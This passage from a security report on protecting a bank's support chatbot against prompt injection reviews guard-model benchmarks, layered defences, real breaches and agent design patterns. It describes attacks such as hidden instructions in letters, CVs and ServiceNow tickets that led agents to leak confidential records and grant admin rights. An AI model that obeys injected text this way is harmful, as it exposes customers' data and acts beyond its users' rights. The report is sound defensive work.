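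Language models with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke each rule. The team then had each example rewritten to comply with the rule while staying on the same topic. This makes the two versions harder to tell apart than, for example, a message about fraud and small talk. The test set has over 100,000 examples, including statements, requests and conversations.

The table gives finance results for seven of the guards. The last column is a rough estimate from the published recall and F1, assuming equal numbers of violations and harmless examples.

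| Guard | Recall | F1 | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion parameters | 86.0% | 0.904 | 4% |
| WildGuard | 77.1% | 0.865 | 1% |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 75.6% | 0.859 | under 1% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrail | 53.0% | 0.641 | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 0.585 | 47% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 82.8% | 0.646 | 74% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.0% | 0.000 | unknown |

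Llama Guard 2 has the second-highest recall in the table, apparently because it flagged most of the finance examples, including harmless ones. Azure Content Safety, a general harm filter, caught none of the violations.

A good result in one domain doesn't carry over to others. Granite Guardian's recall was 86% in finance but about 55% for rules on writing code. Across the whole test, Kang and colleagues found that guards classified conversations more reliably than single requests, possibly because a conversation gives more evidence of what the user wants.

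A guard's finance score is weak evidence of how well it would enforce the bank's own rules. WildGuard did well on the finance test but failed badly on DynaGuard's custom policies. Several of the guards are also out of date. Meta has replaced Llama Guard 2 with versions 3 and 4, OpenAI has released several generations of models since GPT-4o, and IBM's Granite Guardian has reached version 4.1.

### One guard, three false positive rates

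In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guards on 79,331 prompts involving violence, hate, self-harm and similar subjects. They ranked the guards by recall, the share of violations caught, because they consider a missed violation worse than a false alarm. Alibaba's Qwen Guard caught the most, at 84%, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard caught only 25%.

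The ranking looks different once false alarms are counted. The published precision implies that Qwen Guard flagged about 46% of the harmless prompts and GPT-OSS Safeguard about 7%. Part of Qwen Guard's lead also comes from how Harsh and colleagues scored its third label, "controversial", which they counted as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard's recall would have been 47%.

All the harmless prompts came from one collection, where "harmless" meant an automatic toxicity score of 0.5 or lower. Many were probably still unpleasant, so a bank would see fewer false alarms. Harsh and colleagues also left out prompts about security, so their results don't show which guard would stop an attacker.

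Measured false-alarm rates depend heavily on the choice of harmless examples. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of them in *GuardrailAgent* (2026), about 11% in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, and perhaps 47% of Poly-Guard's harmless finance examples. A supplier could accurately quote any of these figures, but none measures how many of the bank's own customers the guard would block.

### What retrieved documents do to a guard

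These tests gave the guard only the prompt or the conversation, but a bank's guard may also see passages that the search program has retrieved. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, measured how often this changes a guard's verdict. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering with the help of retrieval.)

Five guards judged each of 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages on a related subject. On average, a guard's two verdicts differed on 10.9% of the questions, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, and about nine in ten of its changes were errors.

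For output checks, the team showed the guards the same answers with and without the passages. Verdicts changed in 8.4% of cases. People reviewed 150 of these changes and judged 64% to be mistakes. Adding just one passage caused most of the problem, so shortening the input wouldn't solve it. Telling the guards about the passages, or letting them reason for longer, helped only slightly.

The simplest precaution is to give each check only the text it needs. A topic check can read the customer's messages without the staff handbook, while a separate injection check reads the retrieved passages. An output check that compares an answer with its sources needs to read both, so the bank should test that check with its own documents. The guards in the study were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. Newer guards may be more consistent.

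### A layered defence in a support chatbot

A guard's score doesn't show how many attacks succeed against a complete chatbot. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, tested one with a customer-support role and 500 public help documents. It had three layers of defence:

- The input layer looked for known attack phrases and scored each message with a small classifier.
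- The context layer labelled each part of the model's input as coming from the operator, the document collection or the user, told the model to obey only the operator, and scanned retrieved passages.
- The output layer checked answers for leaked instructions, harmful content and changes in the chatbot's manner.

The test used 284 attacks and 224 harmless questions. The table gives averages over three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

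| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0.0% |
| Input layer | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Context layer | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Output layer | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| Context and output layers | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails, default injection checks | 35.1% | 8.4% |
| All three layers | 11.3% | 4.8% |

The three layers together stopped more attacks than any one of them and added a median delay of only 61 milliseconds. Together they reduced the attack success rate by 60.1 percentage points, to 11.3%. Separately, they reduced it by 27.2, 19.6 and 32.8 points, which adds up to 79.6, so the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the individual effects, not larger as Ahmed and colleagues say. A fairer comparison assumes that the layers work independently, which would leave about 17% of attacks successful, so 11.3% is still a good result.

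The 4.8% figure for blocked harmless questions is hard to believe. Ahmed and colleagues count a question as blocked if any layer stops or alters it, so adding a layer cannot lower the rate. The context and output layers alone blocked 7.4%, so the full system should have blocked at least as many. They explain the drop by saying that the context layer lets fewer injections reach the output layer, but harmless questions contain no injections.

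The attack figures are also biased. An attack meant to extract the system prompt counted as successful if the answer's similarity to the prompt was at least 0.85, and the output layer used the same measure and threshold to block answers. For attacks meant to produce harmful content, Llama Guard 2 was both the filter and the judge. A leak in different words, or harm that Llama Guard 2 doesn't recognise, would have passed the filter without counting as a success.

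Some of the attacks were paraphrases of others, and the paper doesn't say whether the team kept all versions of an attack together when splitting the data into training and test sets. The sources described in the text add up to 2,240 attacks, but the table lists 2,840. Newer models have replaced all three that the team tested. The study therefore supports using several layers, but a bank shouldn't expect 11.3% or 4.8% in its own system.

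### A perfect score that nobody wanted to use

Gao, Cumming and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware LLM Agents for Geospatial Data Retrieval*, compared a separate guard with instructions in the system prompt. Their assistant helps people find satellite images and writes requests to an image catalogue. Another language model attacked the assistant over five turns, adapting to each reply. The attacker tried to corrupt the catalogue requests, change the assistant's tone or draw it off topic. A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as a successful attack.

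Every attack scored 0 against a guard built on NeMo Guardrails. Safety instructions in the system prompt worked better than no protection but sometimes failed. Attackers posing as company engineers occasionally got the assistant to write requests that turned off filters and warnings. These attacks scored only 0.09 on average, but some reached the maximum of 1.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless used the system prompt instructions for the rest of their experiments because they found conversations with the guard "overly rigid". They didn't measure how many harmless messages the guard blocked, so its perfect score is hard to interpret. A guard that refused every message would also score 0. The paper shows that the guard was safer than the instructions against these attacks, but doesn't show whether the chatbot was still useful with it.

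The assistant ran on small, cheap models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their developers have since released newer models, so the scores for the system prompt instructions may be out of date.

### What a fixed test set cannot show

A fixed test set measures how well a check catches known attacks, but real attackers see the refusals and change their approach. Developers can also train on a public test set, deliberately or by accident, as PIGuard's results suggest.

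The harmless examples in a test need as much scrutiny as the attacks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) cites an earlier study that reported false positive rates of 0.0% to 0.4% for image guards. Those rates were low because the study had first removed images that the guard wrongly flagged. In the newer paper's own test, guards blocked 76% to 81% of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult. Neither range measures how often guards would block ordinary users.

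Small samples can't confirm the very low false-alarm rates that operators need. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested models as injection filters, and the larger ones raised no false alarms on 125 harmless messages, but the 95% confidence interval for their true rate extends to 2.9%. With no false alarms in *n* harmless messages, the upper end of that interval is roughly 3.7/*n*. A filter would have to process about 7,400 harmless messages without a false alarm to show that its rate is below 0.05%.

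### Testing on the operator's own traffic

The bank can estimate a new check's false positive rate by running it silently for a few weeks. The software records what the check would have blocked but doesn't act on it, and the existing controls stay on. Staff then label a random sample of the flagged messages. Because attacks are so rare, nearly all the flagged messages will be harmless, so the share of all traffic that the check flags is close to its false positive rate even before the labeling.

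Recall is harder to measure. If the check misses five attacks among the nearly 990,000 messages it passes, a random sample of 10,000 of those messages will probably contain none of them. So the bank has to test a copy of the system with its own attacks, planted in customer messages, uploaded letters and the document collection. Staff should write some of these attacks after seeing how the check responds. The bank should also keep some secret from the people who tune the check, so they can't adjust it to catch those particular attacks.

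The bank should rerun these tests and its set of labelled messages whenever the model, the policy or the document collection changes. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025), published by the security training organisation SANS, argues that developers can use automated tests during development to measure how well a chatbot's guidelines resist injection. The description of a related talk in SANS's *SEC536* says that the first run often fails, and that developers can then tighten the controls and use the same tests to decide whether a new version may go live. It also warns that models behave inconsistently and that false positives occur, so the bank should run each test several times and record how often it passes.

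A chatbot that refuses everything will pass an automated attack suite, so each run should also contain several thousand harmless messages, including the borderline cases from the bank's policy and questions from people reporting fraud. The bank should set a limit on how many of these messages a new version may block, as it does for successful attacks.

Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, advises operators to lean towards the less harmful error. With a precision of 0.9%, the check stops about 105 harmless messages for every attack it catches. That is worthwhile only if an average attack would do more than 105 times as much harm as a wrongful block. The check may well meet that standard before the bank posts a card to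 a new address, where a wrongful block means one extra confirmation for the customer. It is much harder to justify for questions about fees, where an attack might gain only a false promise of £12 and a wrongful block sends an honest customer to the telephone queue.

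## What can filters not stop, and what has to protect the system instead?

Some attacks will get past the check wherever the bank sets its threshold. The damage they do depends on what the chatbot can read and which actions it can take, which the bank decides when it designs the system.

### Why a model cannot keep instructions apart from data

David C of the NCSC argued in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection. The parameters in the bank's transaction lookup work because a database processes instructions and data differently, so software can keep the two apart.

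A language model uses its input only to predict the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter who tells a model to score CVs against the requirements for a job. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve him for interview. Both instructions reach the model as tokens, and both affect its prediction. Developers can train the model to give the recruiter's text priority, or put tags around the CV to mark it as data. David C accepts that such techniques make injection harder. But the tags are tokens too, and the model has only learned a tendency to follow them.

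Lists of known bad phrases fail for a related reason. Unlike a database command, which has to follow a strict grammar, a request to a language model can take any wording the model responds to, so an attacker can avoid the phrases on the list. David C warns operators against these filters and against any product whose supplier claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

David C expects a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused if companies build language models into most of their software without designing for prompt injection. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. There was a decade of leaks before safer defaults made such attacks rare.

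### The chatbot as a confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a *confused deputy* when someone with few rights gets it to use its greater rights for them. The fraudster who sent the letter can't order a card on the customer's account, but the chatbot can because it works inside her logged-in session. If the hidden line in the letter makes the model request a card, the bank's software receives what looks like a valid request from the customer.

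In ordinary software, developers can fix this by making the program check the rights of whoever made each request. A language model can't reliably do that because it has no dependable way to tell which part of its input a request came from. David C calls models "inherently confusable" and concludes that operators should reduce the likelihood and the damage of an attack instead of waiting for a complete fix. They should plan as if an attacker could use every tool the model can call. If the bank can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology.

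### What filters are still worth

A filter that can't stop every attack may still be worth running. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, say that filters can't guarantee anything, but acknowledge that when a filter is in place, an attacker has to deceive it as well as the chatbot's own model. The earlier test of a support chatbot provides some evidence that this helps, as three layers of defence cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 71% to 11%.

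David C's argument from how language models work supports the claim that no filter is a guarantee, but it includes no measurements, so it can't show how often attacks succeed. In the chatbot test, filters stopped many prewritten attacks. However, determined attackers who adapt to a filter often get past it.

An attacker can also keep trying, so a filter is more useful when somebody responds to its alarms, for example by restricting an account after five refusals.

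The two sides also differ more in emphasis than in design. David C recommends techniques that make injection harder. OWASP credits defenders' efforts for the low number of recorded incidents, but it too advises operators to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP thinks the most effective approach is to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach.

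### When every answer is harmless

A better filter might correctly judge a message that another filter misjudged, but better judgement doesn't help if the answers are harmless individually and reveal the secret only when combined.

Suppose a customer wants to find the bank's £50 limit and guesses that it is a whole number of pounds up to 128. The chatbot will say whether a fee of a given size needs a manager's approval. Each answer lets her rule out half of the remaining amounts, so seven answers are enough (2⁷ = 128). None of the seven states the limit, and each is a reasonable reply to a question about fees. A monitor that reads the whole conversation could detect the pattern, but not if seven customers ask one question each and share the answers on a forum.

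The bank can prevent this only if the chatbot's answers don't depend on the secret. If the chatbot offers to pass every refund request to staff, its answers would be the same whether the limit was £20 or £100. The bank can be sure of this if it keeps the limit out of every model's input. Customers could still estimate the limit by comparing which refunds staff granted at once, but they could do that without a chatbot.

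### Breaches that never enter the conversation

Checks on messages or answers cannot stop a thief who takes the data by another route, as happened in two breaches at chatbot suppliers in 2025.

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to find sales leads. Its supplier, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers, which let one program use another without a password and are unrelated to the tokens a language model reads. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens.

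*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the keys to export large amounts of data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other systems. They didn't need to send the chatbot any messages, and they didn't exploit any flaw in Salesforce's own platform.

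The damage depended on what each stolen key gave access to. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the keys worked for hundreds of other services, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. The thieves also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves couldn't have read any other accounts at those companies, because only those few were connected to Drift.

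The other supplier, Paradox.ai, runs the chatbot through which people apply for jobs at most McDonald's franchises. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried prompt injection on it in June 2025. According to ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, this failed, apparently because the chatbot could give only preset replies. They then logged in to the site that restaurant managers use, with an easily guessed default password, and found that the server returned any applicant's record if they changed the record number in a request. The server checked that they had logged in but not whether they had a right to that record, which is a failure of authorisation.

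The researchers say they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai replies in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the researchers viewed the details of five candidates, that nobody else had used the account since 2019, and that most of the records contained no personal data. The record number of the researchers' own test application was about 64 million, so the number of people exposed was probably lower than they claimed. But Paradox.ai doesn't dispute that all the records may have been accessible. It admits that none of its earlier penetration tests had found the flaw, and tests of the chatbot's resistance to injection wouldn't have found it either.

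An operator can also expose its chat transcripts by leaving the database unsecured. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes three databases that had no passwords and held 3.7 million chats and 1.4 million audio recordings from the chatbots and voice agents of Sears Home Services, an American repair company. Black Hills Information Security's *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident* describes chatbots as, in effect, data collection systems.

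Wharton's other case involves Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. In February 2026, an automated attacker built by CodeWall got into Lilli's database by using interfaces that required no login and exploiting an SQL injection flaw. McKinsey found no evidence that anyone had reached client data beyond this test. The database also held 95 system prompts, which the attacker could have rewritten. A thief with the same access at the bank might not need to evade the guard model, because he could edit the policy it reads.

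The exposed copy may be held by a supplier the customers have never heard of. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that 302.ai, which resells access to language models, left its clients' files in public storage, including logs from a manufacturer's support chatbot. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the note-taking company Notion confirmed that intruders had obtained some users' AI chats from Fireworks AI. Notion's own systems were intact. It had used Fireworks partly to classify users' queries for usage statistics. A bank that sends its customers' chats to an outside guard model takes a similar risk.

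### ServiceNow's agents and the administrator's rights

Permissions inside an operator's own system can turn a successful injection into a serious breach. ServiceNow sells software that companies use for support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents that can find one another and share a task. The Hacker News (November 2025) reported that the security company AppOmni had found a way to misuse this feature.

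AppOmni tested ServiceNow's agents with an ordinary user who could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. The user wrote an instruction into a new ticket. When an administrator later asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent followed the instruction and recruited a second agent that could read and change records. The agents copied a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user administrator rights and emailed records out of the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

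The agents ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task, so they followed MITRE's rule, described in the first section, that an agent acting for a user should hold no permission the user lacks. The rule didn't help, because the instruction came from someone with far fewer rights than the administrator, which made the agents confused deputies.

ServiceNow told Aaron Costello, who led the research, that the system was working as designed. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, but the feature was still on by default in early 2026. ServiceNow quickly fixed a separate flaw that Costello's team had found, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder using only an email address.

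AppOmni demonstrated the attack in its own test system, not in a known theft, and it sells monitoring software for the problem. But in its reply, ServiceNow disputes only that the behaviour is a flaw, not that the attack works. Customers can change the settings, but it is less reasonable to expect them to, since AppOmni found that the software puts agents into a shared team by default, often without users realising it.

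Costello told AdExchanger that only human approval would fix the problem, but that it would undercut the automation that customers are paying for. AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into separate teams, each with only the agents one task requires, so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records. This limits what the injection can do but doesn't prevent it.

### Protections that work after an injection succeeds

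The most direct protection is the retrieval limit described earlier, which makes the search program return only documents the customer may open. This depends on somebody keeping the permissions correct. If an employee marks a complaint letter as public, the search program will return it to everyone.

Least privilege has to take account of who wrote the text a chatbot processes as well as who is using the chatbot. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, ServiceNow's agent could have categorised the attacker's ticket but couldn't have opened the confidential one. The rule makes the agent less convenient to use, because an administrator who wants it to read a ticket and then repair the problem would have to request the repair separately,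 so that the ticket's text doesn't determine what the agent does.

The bank would have to apply this rule even to the transactions in its own database. Anyone who sends a customer a penny can choose the payment reference that appears there, so a model that reads her transactions is reading text from strangers.

Human approval can stop a harmful action just before it happens, and AppOmni recommends it for every tool that changes records or sends email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, that users may not understand what they are approving, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters. The bank should therefore ask for approval rarely. The confirmation should show the card and address taken directly from the request, because a summary written by the model could repeat details the attacker supplied.

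Keeping secrets out of hidden context also limits what a chatbot can do. Without the £50 limit in its context, it can't sort refund requests into those that front-line staff can grant and those that need a manager. The bank can sort them with ordinary software after the chatbot passes them on, but customers will wait longer for an answer.

### Separating the part that reads from the part that acts

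Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from one principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow it to different degrees:

| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the list | The system refuses requests that nobody foresaw |
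| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content passed to a planned call | The model can't change its plan after seeing a result |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | The task has to divide into small, separate questions |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and calls tools, and another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model returns | The planning model can't reason about text it never sees |
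| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then handles the untrusted data | Change the content the program passes on | The model has to foresee every step |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, before the removal | The answer can't respond to details in the message |

In the dual design, the planning model handles untrusted text by reference. If it needs an email address from a letter, it asks the reading model to find the address, and ordinary software stores the result under a label. The planning model can then tell a tool to use whatever is stored under that label. Because the planning model never sees the contents, an instruction hidden there can't affect its plan.

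Having the model write a program takes this further. In the paper's example, a user tells an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. The model writes a program with three steps: read the calendar, have another model format the entries, and send the result to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can change what the email says, but not who receives it, because the program fixed the address before any model read the calendar. CaMeL, a 2025 framework by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, uses this approach. David C calls it one of the first major publications on reducing injection through design.

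Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten imagined products, including a resume screener and a medical chatbot. The designs show clearly which actions an injection can't cause, but they are based on reasoning rather than trials, so they don't show how many customers would give up on a chatbot built this way.

### Rebuilding the bank's chatbot

The most relevant of the ten products is a furniture shop's support chatbot. A topic classifier protects it poorly because it assigns one label to the whole message, so an attacker can put a forbidden question next to an ordinary one about furniture. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose a list of permitted requests instead. If a model has to tidy up the result, it should receive only a cleaned version of the request, not the customer's own words.

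The bank can do the same. In the rebuilt chatbot, the first model reads the customer's message and chooses from a list: show transactions, explain a fee, ask staff for a refund, freeze a card, search the help pages, or speak to a person. The model receives no account data. Ordinary software carries out the choice using the customer's own permissions and shows an answer written by staff, with the date and amount filled in.

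A second model answers general questions. It receives published help pages and a short version of the question, such as "how to dispute a late fee", and it has no tools. Neither model's input includes the staff handbook, passwords or the £50 limit.

A third model, which also has no tools, reads uploaded letters and can return only one of a few labels, such as "claims to come from the bank". A hidden line in a fraudster's letter could still make it return the wrong label, so the chatbot never calls a letter genuine, whatever the label. Instead, the chatbot tells the customer to ring the number on the back of her card.

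Customers can no longer order a card to a new address through the chatbot and have to do it in the bank's app, after proving who they are. Freezing a card stays on the list because the bank can reverse it, and the customer confirms it on a separate screen. This is what happens to each breach:

| Breach | After the rebuild |
|---|---|
| A hidden line in a letter orders a card | Gone. The model that reads letters has no tools, and the chatbot can't order cards. |
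| The chatbot confirms that a fraudster's letter is genuine | Gone. The bank's software gives the same advice about every letter. |
| The chatbot reveals the £50 limit | Gone, though customers can still estimate it from the refunds that staff grant. |
| An answer contains another customer's complaint | Gone, unless an employee publishes the complaint as a help page. |
| The chatbot promises a refund | Gone from answers that staff wrote, but still possible in answers based on the help pages. |
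| A thief uses a customer's stolen password | Remains. The thief can see whatever she can see. |
| A fraudster persuades a customer to confirm an action | Remains. |
| A supplier loses the bank's keys or exposes its transcripts | Remains. Narrower keys and earlier deletion reduce the loss. |

The keys and transcripts need protections that don't involve language. The bank can give each supplier a short-lived key that opens only the records that supplier needs, require a login on every interface, close old test accounts, and have the server check that the customer is allowed to see each record before returning it.

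The rebuilt chatbot is noticeably less helpful. A customer might write that she missed a payment because her mother is in hospital, and ask whether the bank can do anything about the £12 fee and next month's bill. The old chatbot could respond to all of this in one answer. The new one can explain the fee, offer to request a refund and suggest speaking to a person, but its answers don't reflect what she has told it.

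The chatbot also cannot answer "Which of my subscriptions went up this year?", because no item on the list covers that question and no model sees the customer's transactions. The bank could add a model that reads them, as long as it has no tools and its answers go only to her, without links or images. Text that a stranger writes in a payment reference could still make that model give a false total or repeat a fraudster's phone number, so the bank would need to check its answers.
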